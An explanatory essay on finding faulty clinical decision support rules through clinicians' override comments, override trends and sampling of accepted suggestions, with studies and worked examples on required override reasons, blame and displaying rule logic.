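- A rule was supposed to warn when a patient taking digoxin, a heart drug, had low potassium or no recent test. It also appeared when the laboratory had entered a word such as "hemolyzed" instead of a number. One doctor wrote "Inappropriate warning as K is 4.3". After the repair, alerts fell from 977 a week to 474.
- Another rule recommended a beta blocker to patients who were already taking one. It identified beta blockers by drug class, and the database put carvedilol in a class of its own, "alpha/beta blocker". The comments included "On carvedilol!!!!!!!" and "you are stupid".
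- A third rule asked for blood tests in patients taking cyclosporine, which suppresses the immune system. It didn't check how they took the drug, so it also appeared for people using cyclosporine eye drops, who don't need the test.

The cyclosporine rule worked as coded but was wrong for the patient because it didn't account for a relevant fact. The pneumonia rule likewise doesn't account for penicillin allergy.

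Aaron and colleagues also tested whether a computer could pick out the rules most worth investigating. They ranked the 120 rules in three ways. The simplest used the share of a rule's alerts that drew any comment. The second used the share of a rule's comments that contained words or punctuation from a list of signs of irritation. For the third, a person labeled ten comments per rule as worth investigating or not, and the researchers trained a text classifier to label the rest. The classifier was a naive Bayes model, which weighs how often each word occurs in the two groups.

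| Ranking | Faulty rules in the top 20 | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | About 12 | 0.5 |
| Share of alerts with a comment | 8 | 0.487 |
| Irritated words | 16 | 0.723 |
| Text classifier | 17 | 0.738 |

The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty rule ranks above a randomly chosen sound one. By this measure, the share of alerts with a comment did no better than chance. The word list did almost as well as the classifier and took much less work.

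The word list may work less well in other networks, because the researchers built it by searching this network's override comments and so fitted it to the way those doctors complain. They also used the comments to set the standard for judging the rankings, so a broken rule whose users wrote nothing informative would have counted as sound. This favours any method that looks for informative comments.

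The comments averaged 25 characters, and there were about 55 a day on the 120 rules, so the network didn't need a ranking. Its staff decided to read every comment daily, with the irritated ones highlighted.

The simplest ranking failed when Aaron's team used it to compare different rules. A correct alert can draw many comments because it interrupts people at a bad moment, and a broken one can draw few because it is easy to dismiss. This is less of a problem for the invented case, which compared override rates for the same rule across different children. The alert should have been about equally disruptive each time, so a difference in rates is more likely to come from the rule's content.

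### What sudden changes add

Comments are only one way to find a fault. In *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018) collected 68 cases from 14 US sites and classified them by cause, how they were discovered, when they began, and whether they produced too many alerts or too few. The most frequent causes were errors in building or conceiving the rule, and new codes or terms that the rule didn't recognise. Staff learned of most of the faults from users' reports. Aaron and colleagues report that only five of the 68 were found through override comments, although that was before anyone there routinely read the comments.

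Similar faults recurred at different sites. *Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement* (Rubins, McCoy and colleagues, 2022) describes an alert that warned anaesthetists when a heart surgery patient had not received a beta blocker. One user overrode it with the comment "already received beta blocker". The patient had taken the beta blocker carvedilol twice, but the rule's list of beta blockers omitted it. Adding carvedilol to the list cut the alerts by 97 per cent. A health ministry could check new rules for such known faults before releasing them.

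A nightly report is too slow for some faults. At one of the two health systems that Rubins and colleagues studied, staff who wanted a screenshot temporarily changed an alert about a dangerous drug interaction so that it appeared for every patient over 18, then released that version by mistake. Within minutes of the clinics opening, users were clicking a frowning face on the alert to open a feedback form. The team fixed the rule within four hours, but the alert had already appeared in 2,042 patient encounters. The corrected alert appears in one or two encounters a day.

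Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, started from the number of overrides instead. They took about 1,500 alerts that interrupted staff at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, in the first half of 2023, sorted them by that number and plotted each alert's trend. They then repeated this by type of user, hospital and department. A panel of more than thirty experts discussed the results, and smaller groups investigated any alert that the panel couldn't explain.

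Eleven alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Eight had been stable for months, and three had risen sharply. One of the three warned that a patient's isolation precautions didn't match the infection on record. Programmers found no error in its logic and no recent change to it. But the hospital had just stopped requiring everyone to wear masks against COVID-19, which the investigators listed as one of several causes of the surge. A reviewer who checked only the code would have approved this rule, just as she might approve a pneumonia rule that correctly implemented an outdated guideline.

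The method is good at finding the alerts that interrupt people most, but those alerts are not always faulty. Staff overrode the eight stable alerts about 95 per cent of the time, and the paper calls them the "most malfunctioning". Yet the panel attributed four of them to regulatory requirements. Correcting a threshold would not fix those four, even if nurses find them useless.

### Empty reasons and justified overrides

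All these methods work better when workers say why they disagree, but many don't. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, examined two Saudi hospitals where doctors overrode 4.2 million of 4.4 million drug alerts in two and a half years. The software required doctors to choose a reason from a menu, but one option was "no overridden reason selected", which they chose for 37.7 per cent of overrides. Another 43.3 per cent carried the reason "physician approved override", which only restates that a physician overrode the alert.

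Doctors typed a comment in fewer than 0.5 per cent of overrides, and 68 per cent of the 13,461 entries were meaningless, such as "S" or "Gjgfh". That leaves about one intelligible comment per thousand overrides. The Boston method would have had few usable comments relative to the number of alerts, although a few thousand is still more than anyone at most hospitals reads.

A doctor who gives a clear reason for an override may still be wrong, so the override doesn't prove that the rule is bad. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of drug alerts. In many of these studies, experts judged whether doctors were right to override the alerts.

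| Type of alert | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|
| All types | 29.4% to 100% |
| Drug allergy | 63.4% to 100% |
| Interaction between two drugs | 0% to 95% |
| Dose | 43.9% to 88.8% |
| Kidney function | 27% to 87.5% |

The review's own table of studies includes a figure of 12 per cent for kidney alerts, so the last range should start lower. With ranges this wide, a hospital can't rely on figures from elsewhere to judge whether its own overrides are mostly justified or mostly careless, so it has to check a sample of them.

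In the Saudi study, two clinical pharmacists assessed 307 overridden alerts and judged that doctors had been right to override 244 of them, or 79 per cent. That figure doesn't describe overrides in general, because the researchers sampled most alert types in roughly equal numbers, while four fifths of all alerts were about duplicate drugs. Overrides of allergy alerts were least often judged right. The pharmacists agreed with 23 of 37 overrides of alerts about a drug allergy and only 16 of 37 about a newly recorded one.

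In the same sample, the pharmacists found that 246 of the 307 alerts had appeared in accordance with their rules. Since 244 overrides were appropriate, at least 183 alerts, or 60 per cent, must have followed their rules and still been appropriately overridden. Some of these were warnings that a doctor could reasonably note and set aside, so they weren't all misapplied. But an institution that checked only whether its rules ran as coded would have found nothing wrong with any of them.

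These were drug warnings, which interrupt a doctor who has already decided what to prescribe. A nurse who asks an app to classify a child will probably override it less often, so each override may be more informative.

### Errors that nobody rejected

If the nurse gives the 10-month-old two tablets, the log records only an accepted suggestion. The errors that workers accept do the most harm, so reviewing overrides alone makes performance look better than it is. In another invented example, 95 per cent of an app's 10,000 suggestions are right. Workers accept 95 per cent of the right ones and reject 30 per cent of the wrong ones.

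| | Accepted | Overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Right suggestions | 9,025 | 475 |
| Wrong suggestions | 350 | 150 |

A reviewer who investigated all 625 overrides would find 150 errors and miss 350. She couldn't work out what share of errors the workers caught, because she wouldn't know how many they had let through. If she also checked 300 randomly chosen accepted suggestions, she would expect to find about 11 wrong. She could then estimate that workers catch between 20 and 44 per cent of wrong suggestions. From this rough estimate, a ministry could learn that its workers miss most errors, which it couldn't learn from overrides alone.

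A mistyped age can't be detected from the record alone, so a supervisor could re-examine about one child in thirty before the family leaves, with the vaccination card in hand. That takes a lot of time in a clinic with one nurse. Focusing on suggestions that a small change in one input would reverse should find more errors for the same effort, as long as the supervisor also checks some of the others to see what that approach misses.

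Problems are even harder to find when a suggestion fails to appear, because a doctor can't comment on an alert she didn't see. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) found that such failures were particularly difficult to detect. Monitoring how often each rule produces a suggestion would reveal a rule that suddenly stopped producing them, but not one that had produced none since its release. It also wouldn't reveal that no rule covers choking. To find such gaps, the institution has to review some consultations in which the app suggested nothing.

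### What a compulsory reason does

The obvious way to fill an empty log is to require workers to give a reason when they reject a suggestion. This also changes their behaviour, because rejecting a suggestion then takes more effort than accepting it. Designers sometimes want that effect. Behavioural researchers call the technique "accountable justification" and theorise that people act more carefully when they have to explain themselves.

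In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied an alert about patients with kidney disease and high blood pressure in 15 US primary care clinics. The alert showed the criteria that had triggered it, linked to the guidelines, and offered a drug order with the box already ticked. Before continuing, the doctor had to accept the alert, postpone it or give a reason for overriding it.

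The alert appeared 1,243 times. Doctors overrode it 59.6 per cent of the time, most often with the reason "will repeat the blood pressure measurement", which a careful doctor might well do. Another 14.6 per cent of the time, they chose "remind me next visit", the only way to avoid the alert without giving a reason. In 18 cases the doctor postponed it again. Samal and colleagues think that some doctors may have used this option as a workaround, although others probably had more urgent things to discuss.

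Mistaken acceptance was the more serious problem. In four cases, doctors appear to have signed a drug order by mistake, and the patients told them. One patient wrote that losartan was on her list although she had never taken it. Samal and colleagues note that earlier research links such errors to alerts that block the user from continuing. The count includes only cases that patients noticed and doctors recorded as errors. The log would have shown each of them as an accepted suggestion.

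Blood pressure fell more in the trial's alert group than under usual care, and more patients received an order that matched the advice (49.9 per cent, compared with 34.6 per cent). But the alert combined a required reason with a ticked box, an explanation and an interruption, so the trial can't show what the required reason contributed.

Requiring workers to give a reason for each override might discourage justified overrides as well as mistaken ones. Suppose workers reject 24 of 100 suggestions, of which 18 are right and six are wrong, and the requirement deters a third of each kind of rejection. Workers then accept six more right suggestions and two more wrong ones. The acceptance rate rises from 76% to 84%, but workers catch four errors instead of six.

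A trial that measured compliance would count all eight as progress. This matters when reading broad comparisons such as *Features of effective computerised clinical decision support systems* (Roshanov, Fernandes and colleagues, 2013), which looked across 162 randomised trials for features that distinguish effective systems. It judged effectiveness by improvements in the process of care or in patients' outcomes, so a link between success and requiring a reason for each override would not show that health workers still made justified overrides.

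Visible justifications for antibiotics raise the same question in a milder form. A doctor who orders an antibiotic against the guideline has to write a reason that colleagues can read in the patient's record. Most of the prescriptions this targets are ones the guideline is meant to prevent, so some deterrence is intended. When a suggestion is misapplied, however, the person who has to explain the override is right. If a pneumonia app required a written reason, the extra work would fall on the nurse who had read the vaccination card and caught the mistake, while a nurse who hadn't read it would write nothing.

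A lighter design would let the worker reject a suggestion with one tap, then choose from a few reasons that each call for a different fix: "entered data wrong", "doesn't fit this child", "differs from the guideline", or "medicine not available". Typing would be optional. The app could also ask for a reason after a small random share of acceptances, so that accepting would not always be the fastest option.

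### Blame and the record

An override log also identifies who disagreed with the software. If a child becomes very ill after a nurse rejects the suggested antibiotic, a manager can find her name in the log. A nurse who expects that may accept the suggestion on the screen but give one tablet instead of two because she thinks that is best. Or she may change the child's age until the app gives the advice she wants. Either way, the log shows that she accepted the app's advice, with no sign that she disagreed. In the second case, it also contains a false age that looks like a correct entry.

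In the kidney trial, doctors' clicks did not match the care their patients received, even though fear played no part. Doctors signed only about a third of the orders they had placed through the alert, but their patients were more likely than other patients to receive the recommended treatment, because doctors often ordered it elsewhere in the record. A log of clicks alone would have understated the alert's influence. For an app that suggests amoxicillin, the institution should compare the suggestion with the tablets the worker handed out.

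Removing names would reduce the fear but make faults harder to investigate. The teams that Rubins and colleagues describe contact the person who commented, ask what happened and report back on the repair. They found that users appreciated knowing somebody had received their feedback. This matters because many override comments are written like messages to a colleague, but nobody receives them. Keeping names but barring managers from using the log in disciplinary cases seems a better compromise than anonymity, provided that workers trust the ban.

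Fear and deference also limit the search for irritated words, because it depends on workers being confident enough to type "you are stupid" at a computer. The community health workers in Uttar Pradesh tended to doubt their own knowledge when the app contradicted them. If such workers comment at all, they might write "please check age", which a list of angry words would miss. A ministry would need a list built from its own workers' comments in their own languages, or someone to read every comment.

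### Whether a visible rule makes comments more useful

A nurse who can see the rule should be able to say what is wrong with it. If she wrote "card says 10 months" in the log, the reviewer would know to check the data entry form, and if she wrote "booklet says 50", the reviewer would know to check the code. If she wrote only "wrong", the reviewer wouldn't know where to look. If nurses do give specific reasons in practice, a rule trace could be worth displaying even where it doesn't help them catch more errors, because it would help the institution find errors.

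The comments in the kidney trial fit this idea. Doctors could see the criteria and disputed them individually: "Does not have CKD" (chronic kidney disease), "Repeat BP normal", "home BP excellent". Another wrote "angioedema to ACE!", meaning that the recommended class of drug had caused dangerous swelling in the patient. The alerts were supposed to suggest a different drug for patients with that allergy on record, so the comment may have exposed a gap in the record. Doctors typed 98 comments on 742 overrides, or 13 per cent, far more than in the Saudi hospitals. But the two settings had different alerts, menus and workloads. Doctors in Boston also wrote precise comments on the cyclosporine rule, although its alert didn't say how the rule had identified the patient.

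A change to a group of sepsis alerts comes closer to a test. Rubins and colleagues report that when the alerts first appeared, users constantly replied that their patients were not septic and that they didn't understand why they were seeing the warning. The team rewrote the alerts to show the risk factors, vital signs and laboratory values behind each one. The alerts appeared as often as before, but Rubins and colleagues say clinicians liked them better. They don't report whether clinicians' comments became more specific, or whether the team found more faults as a result.

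None of these studies compared comments on the same rule with and without its conditions displayed. A health ministry could do this cheaply by showing the trace in a randomly chosen half of its clinics. A reviewer who didn't know which clinics the override comments came from would then mark whether each one named a wrong value, a disputed condition or a missing fact. The ministry could also plant a harmless mistake in the displayed text, such as a reference to an outdated edition of the booklet, and count the days until someone found it through the log.
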